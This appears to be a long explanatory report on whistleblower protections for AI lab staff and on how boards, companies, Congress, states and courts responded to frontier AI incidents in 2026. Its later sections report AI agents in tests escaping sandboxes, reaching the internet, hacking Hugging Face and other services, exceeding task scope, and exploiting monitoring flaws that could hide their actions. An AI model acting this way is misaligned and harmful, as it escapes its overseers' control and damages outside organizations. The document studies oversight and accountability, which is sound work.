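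The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers far more people. Better Regulation's *Article 4 Personal scope* lists employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, if they learned of the breach through their work. The directive now also applies to breaches of the AI Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission had said that protection against retaliation would cover reports of such breaches from August 2, 2026.

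The directive still requires a breach, but it defines "breach" to include conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without violating them. This could help an employee whose company has found a loophole in the AI Act, but not one who reports a danger that the Act does not address at all.

The AI Office has had its own reporting tool since November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a maker of general-purpose models can anonymously send documents through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI reports that three staff members receive all the reports and need the person's consent to share identifying information. They should confirm receipt within seven days and report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI helped design the channel and says it cannot verify how well these protections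 work in practice.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but the directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. It would not help most of Google DeepMind's London staff either, because Britain has left the EU. The tool offers them all confidentiality and an expert reader, but if their employer identified them anyway, they would have to rely on local law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

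Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two Republican and three Democratic senators as cosponsors.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would protect two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which the bill defines as a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. A system counts as emerging if it matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. A report that anyone in the building could copy the weights of a laboratory's newest model would therefore qualify, but the same report about a much older model might not.

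The second kind concerns an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The second definition would close most of the gap for lawful dangers. It has no casualty threshold, so an employee would not have to predict 50 victims. But the definition refers to a failure to respond, and a company might argue that it cannot have failed to respond to a danger nobody had reported. A court would probably reject this argument if the company had created the danger, though clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

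The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else working for the company who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence could lose protection.

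Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. That complaint follows the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. Nothing in the bill clearly extends that deadline, so someone who waited a year to find a lawyer might be too late. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The six-year limit that Legal 500 describes as the time to file a claim applies to the lawsuit, and another limit of three years runs from when the employee learned the important facts.

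The bill's remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. If an engineer on $400,000 a year was out of work for 18 months, doubling would raise her $600,000 in lost salary to $1.2 million. She might also have lost $1.5 million in shares that would have vested in that time. The bill does not specify whether shares count as back pay. If they do, that amount would double to $3 million.

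No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill would override an exit agreement that forbade her to talk to Congress, but not a promise never to criticize the company on television, because it does not protect public criticism.

The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

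In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a long debate but fails if one senator objects. A different AI bill had failed this way earlier that month, when Senator Rand Paul objected to a requirement for emergency shutdown switches, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Grassley's attempt also failed, and Legal 500 described his bill as still pending on November 5.

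### One engineer, three conversations

A hypothetical engineer at a frontier laboratory discovers that agents in a training run have internet access and that nobody is reading their transcripts. The run breaks no law, and the company never promised to monitor such runs, either in its safety framework or to investors. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then tells an outside evaluator, and finally a journalist. The table shows whether each law would protect her at each step.

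| Law | Manager | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | No, because nobody misled investors | No | No |
| California's general law | No, because she reports no violation | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee and reasonably fears a catastrophe as the law defines it | No | No |
| New York's general law, if she works there | Yes, if she reasonably sees a substantial and specific danger | No | No |
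| EU directive, if EU law governs her contract | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU rules | No, unless the company uses the evaluator to receive reports | Only for a suspected breach, and under further conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably not | No |

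She would have been safer having her second conversation with a government official. SB 53 would protect her if she reported to California's attorney general, and the federal bill would extend protection to reports made to Congress. LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so a letter to her senator might not be protected today.

It is strange that these laws omit evaluators, since laboratories now invite them in to find exactly this kind of problem. Under the federal bill, an employee might argue that an evaluator paid by the company is "working for the employer" and has authority to investigate. That argument would be harder to make about METR, which takes no payment from laboratories, so talking to the more independent evaluator could be riskier for her. A written company rule allowing the conversation would protect her more than any of these laws.

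Going to the journalist could also weaken her claim about her earlier warning to the manager. If the company then dismissed her, it could say it did so because she had revealed confidential information to the press. A court might accept this as a legitimate, independent reason even if the warning had annoyed the people involved.

European law is the only law in the table that protects disclosure to the press. A person may go public if an official report did not lead to appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But she must still suspect a breach, and this example doesn't involve one.

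Small changes to the facts would alter these answers. If the company's framework had promised to monitor every training run, any California employee could report the broken promise to a manager or the state, but still could not safely tell the journalist about it.

### Company channels and outside advice

Companies also have their own policies on raising concerns. OpenAI published one in 2024 and offered staff an anonymous hotline. In its safety framework that year, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to contact the executive responsible for the framework, and a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that executive. Such policies can cover dangers that break no law, and reports made under them can reach people able to fix the problem the same day.

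A company cannot guarantee that its investigators will be independent. LawAI warns that in-house lawyers who run an internal reporting channel owe their duty to the company, not the employee. A company may also change its policy, and a promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce in court unless a law or contract supports it.

AIWI found that all six named whistleblowers it studied had tried internal channels before going outside. It also collected 16 anonymous cases from the press and concluded that internal channels had been missing, inadequate or part of the problem in each. We cannot infer from these cases how often internal reports work, because an employee whose company promptly fixes a problem has no reason to call a reporter.

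Before reporting anything, employees can get free, independent advice from lawyers through AIWI's Contact Hub, even if they want to remain anonymous. AIWI's partner, The Signals Network, also supports whistleblowers. AIWI recommends talking to a lawyer before raising a concern, even inside the company, because whether a law applies can depend on how the concern is worded and who receives it. In the hypothetical, a lawyer could have told the engineer to describe a specific danger in writing and send the report to the attorney general instead of the evaluator.

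A lawyer cannot create protection that the law does not provide, prevent a dismissal or promise that the employer will never identify the employee as the source. Even a good claim may take years, during which the employee might have no salary.

### Proposals to widen the bill, and the objections

In LawAI's view, a good law would let anyone able to spot a serious risk report it and help a government investigation without fear of retaliation. To do that, the federal bill would have to protect evaluators as well as employees. Congress could also protect employees who report to registered evaluators, and allow public disclosure as a last resort, as the EU does. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial rewards. Adding them would help people who expect never to work in the industry again, but if rewards came from fines, there would be no money for them when the company had broken no law.

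Companies could reasonably object that wider protection would expose trade secrets. A description of an unmonitored training run might reveal how the company trains its models. Federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer in the hypothetical therefore could not rely on it. Congress could extend this immunity to reports of substantial dangers. Such reports would pose little risk to the company if they went to evaluators bound by confidentiality rather than to a newspaper.

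Disclosures of classified information are harder to protect. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information untouched (EUR-Lex, 2024), and the American bill's protection for "lawful" acts would probably have the same effect. As intelligence agencies do more of the testing of frontier models, more evidence of danger may become classified. An engineer would then need to report it to an official with the right clearance, and the bill does not name one.

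Employers also worry about frivolous claims. An engineer who expected to lose his job for poor work could report a vague danger and then call his dismissal retaliation. Many such claims would fail because the employee must reasonably believe in a specific danger, and a company with a record of his poor work could show that it would have dismissed him anyway. But the company would need clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard, so some managers might keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit. Under the aviation procedure that the bill borrows, the only penalty for a frivolous complaint is that the employee must pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

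## How companies, legislators and courts responded

Whistleblower laws protect people who give warnings but rarely require the recipients to act. Warnings about the frontier laboratories reached directors, executives, members of Congress, state attorneys general and judges. Some of them could dismiss a chief executive or sue a company, while others could do little more than write a letter.

### The board that dismissed Altman

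In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power over the company than anyone else who might receive a warning about it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business, so it could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17 it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

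The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was about safety, as people often remember it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the decision. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown in trust, and that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety either.

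The board's legal power was of little use once the staff could move to Microsoft within days. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves, but they would have needed to persuade employees whose shares depended on the company's survival. Any later board with good grounds to dismiss a popular executive has to expect that staff will threaten to leave.

OpenAI then gave some of its directors a narrower power, which was to delay a model's release over safety concerns without dismissing anyone. In May 2024, two weeks after Jan Leike resigned, it created a Safety and Security Committee that initially included Altman. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that it could delay releases.

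The committee gained legal backing in 2025, when OpenAI needed clearance from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement that requires the internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks, citing Politico (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The 2025 terms let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

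But OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped the test in which the attack began, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any case in which the committee blocked anything. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 addressed their open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies. OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day, but the committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

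### What the companies paused

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, 2026, four weeks after it publicly disclosed the breach. It had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the stricter approach to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

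Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident the company had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed this work piece by piece. Some of Astra's training met the new standards, but a significant number of other jobs had to wait for safer environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and began releasing Astra six days later.

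OpenAI paused more broadly in September, suspending training and most internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on September 20. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

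This pause led to repairs that also protect other companies. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool widely used on the web. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem.

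Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked. OpenAI disclosed this on October 23, so for 22 days outsiders could reasonably believe that training was still paused.

In September, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesman replied that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI added safeguards, but it alone decided when they were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said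 on October 22 that they had not verified the repairs.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. This is stronger evidence of caution than an essay would be, because delaying a product can cost a company revenue. The delay does not prevent OpenAI from using the model internally or training its successor.

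On August 31, a month after disclosing its own models' breaches, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It released Mythos 5.2 in November, so the pause did not stop its development of new models.

| Measure | What the company stopped | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Over |
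| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Over since August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and most internal use of its most capable models | Over since October 1, with internet access blocked |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently still in force |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Apparently over, since Anthropic described a pause of several weeks |
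| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations | Unclear |
| Anthropic, undated | The first stage of training for a recent model, delayed for security work | Unclear |

Changes to a company's rules could outlast a pause. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the document's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledges one reason for tightening its safety requirements in *The Defender’s Window*, writing that the breach showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. OpenAI's commitment to the new safety requirements it mentioned to Mills in November will be tested when a rival is about to launch something better.

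### Executives' calls for limits

Some of the strongest calls for restraint came from people who run the laboratories. In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until laboratories shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

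Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research toward AI that can improve itself because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He stressed that this did not mean he thought a great acceleration was right for the whole field. He thought the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that defenders will need them against other people's AI.

Six days later, Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators, which it could do unilaterally and has begun doing with METR. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

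On November 22 Pachocki made a more specific proposal, that developers agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not cross it until they reach a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The milestone might be an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formulas are:

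loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower numbers are better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He did not propose that range as the limit.

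Gladstone's cap on training operations would allow more capable models as training methods improve. A perplexity limit would avoid this weakness because a developer with a better method would reach the limit sooner but would still have to stop there.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because each laboratory tests on different data. Training after the first stage can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in that stage. This is a serious gap because a model could be under the limit and still have learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Pachocki therefore wants several measurements and common standards for evaluation.

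OpenAI's chief scientist named no initial limit and no date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed his essay, but no other company has publicly agreed to follow it. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called for urgent progress on safety around the same time, but he did not accept any limit on Meta's models in the remarks quoted by Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

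### Anthropic's warning to investors

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in a November 10 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) takes this account from a lawsuit that cites the filing.

Investors were not deterred. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19, the largest stock-market listing on record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose 17% that day. These figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The center, a critic of the company, led a public statement released the day before the listing that accused Anthropic of racing toward superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments.

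Companies have a legal reason to list even unlikely risks, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, but better evidence of who would pay for the damage. If insurers could not cover it, Anthropic probably could not either, which weakens Jensen Huang's argument that fear of liability will keep laboratories careful.

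### Congress and the New York City Council

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 brought an unusually quick response from Congress, if one report is right. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported four days later that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that posed a catastrophic risk. The article credits the support of Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

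The article gives no title or number for the bill, so its description needs confirmation. Four days is also very little time to draft a bill and find sponsors from both parties. If the bill exists in this form, senators had probably been working on it already, and the resignation was a good time to announce it. Cruz's support would still be notable, because he had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

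That same week, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. The inquiry does not appear to have produced public findings. On October 5 the New York City Council heard from laboratory representatives and recently departed employees at a hearing on AI risk. A city council has little power over a training run in California, but a hearing lets its members question people from the laboratories in public.

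Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of November 13. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, Constantin reports. OpenAI had resumed training four weeks earlier and announced this six days before the letter's date. If the members of Congress following the company most closely missed its announcement, voters are unlikely to know which pauses are in force.

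OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the October letter. It had replied to an earlier letter from Casar on August 31, so it may have answered this one privately. The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not issue a subpoena on their own. Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, and from January they should be able to use committees to demand the same answers.

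### The federal inquiry and California's lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on September 30. The commission does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty.

California has gone further. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

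Bonta makes two main legal claims. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. His office says the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, endangering public safety and interfering with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations.

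OpenAI's own documents could help him with the first claim, because in them the company admitted that the models in its cyber tests lacked systems to review and block risky activity. He would still need a public statement that contradicted this admission. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the state must show harm to the public at large, not just to the companies the agents attacked.

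Bonta calls the breach one of at least 80 cyber incidents and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing. News accounts of the complaint do not define "incident", so the count could include anything from an attack by hundreds of agents to one agent reading a page it should not have opened. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which suggests the true scale is not much smaller than Bonta claims.

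The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's lawyers describing the company's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), and it has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. California's whistleblower laws protect some reports to the attorney general, so this invitation may matter to laboratory employees.

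OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models did. He said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. He complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Anthropic's breaches support his point about the industry, but they do not refute the claim that OpenAI misled people. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too.

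Bonta wants financial penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, a negligible amount for a company of its size. The state could ask for far more by counting every customer it says OpenAI misled. A court order would probably change the company's behavior more than either penalty, because OpenAI would have to satisfy a judge as well as its own staff. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

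### Lawsuits that seek a halt

On November 12, four nonprofit groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. They are asking for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

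The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that break other laws or violate public policy. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), based on the complaint, reports that the groups list five practices as unlawful, including developing self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence. They also cite a California law that prevents developers from escaping responsibility by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

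Much of the groups' evidence comes from the executives. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups point to Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25% chance that AI would lead to disastrous outcomes, and to Altman's 2015 remark that it would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They cited Anthropic's November 10 filing within two days. If such quotations persuade courts, company lawyers may tell executives to stop discussing the danger in public, and everyone else would lose a useful source of information.

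Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, as the law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted its own resources to respond to a threat, so the nonprofits may argue that they have spent money on the dangers of AI. They would then have to persuade a judge to stop lawful research because of harm that has mostly not happened. The judge would also need a way to measure whether a new model was more capable than the last, and Pachocki's proposal has the same problem.

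States have asked for narrower limits. Florida first sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, weeks before the breach. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The suit initially concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida added its request about new models in September, and that request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

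### What came before each change

The table follows some of the main warnings and incidents to their results. The delay is the time until the recipient's first known response.

| Warning or incident | Recipient | First response | Delay | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | The press, then OpenAI | OpenAI promised to change the terms | Days | OpenAI said it would release former employees |
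| Two employees' email about monitoring, months before July 2026 | OpenAI executives | They said tests had to proceed quickly | Unknown | No new protocols followed, according to the employees |
| Alert about agents scanning a network, June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | They let the test continue | Same day | Agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later |
| Hugging Face breach, public on July 21 | California's attorney general | Formal investigation | About six weeks | Lawsuit filed, no ruling |
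| Coxon's resignation, September 8 | The public and Congress | Three senators reportedly backed a bill | Four days | No federal law |
| Research model's internet access, September 20 | OpenAI | It paused training | Same day | Training resumed after 11 days, without internet access |
| Dismissed researchers' letter, October 8 | OpenAI's oversight bodies | Its research leaders defended the dismissals | One day | The dismissals stand |
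| House Democrats' letter, October 29 | Altman | No public answer | Deadline passed on November 13 | None known |

The largest changes inside OpenAI came after incidents. The company paused training on the day a model reached the internet, but its employees' warning about the same kind of weakness before the breach had reportedly changed nothing. The warning may still have helped, since people who have already diagnosed a problem can propose a remedy more quickly once executives listen.

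Publicity preceded the change to the exit agreements. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public criticism works partly because many people at the laboratories want to do the right thing, and partly because companies fear losing staff who think their employer is in the wrong. If he is right, publicity and staff departures often act together, so crediting only one makes little sense.

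OpenAI's reasons for creating the Safety and Security Committee are hard to separate. It created the committee two weeks after Leike resigned, but during those two weeks the press also exposed the exit agreements. OpenAI announced the committee along with the news that it had begun training its next frontier model, which would have been a reason to review safety even if nobody had left.

The timing of litigation can also be misleading. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, the day California sued, so it must have negotiated them before the lawsuit. It linked them to the White House Accord, but it had known about the state's investigation since September and may have wanted outside oversight to point to if Bonta sued. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although the inquiry looks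 like a response because it became public two months after the breach.

The breach led both California to investigate and OpenAI to improve its monitoring, so the better monitoring does not show that the investigation worked. Accounts differ on the cause of the September pause. OpenAI attributed it to the configuration error of September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

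OpenAI's internal records could settle some of these questions. If staff drafted the new monitoring rules before any reporter called, publicity did not prompt them. If executives rejected the same rules in June and approved them in August, the breach probably caused the change. California's lawyers can request such records in their lawsuit, and a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents that it did not provide in response to the subpoenas.
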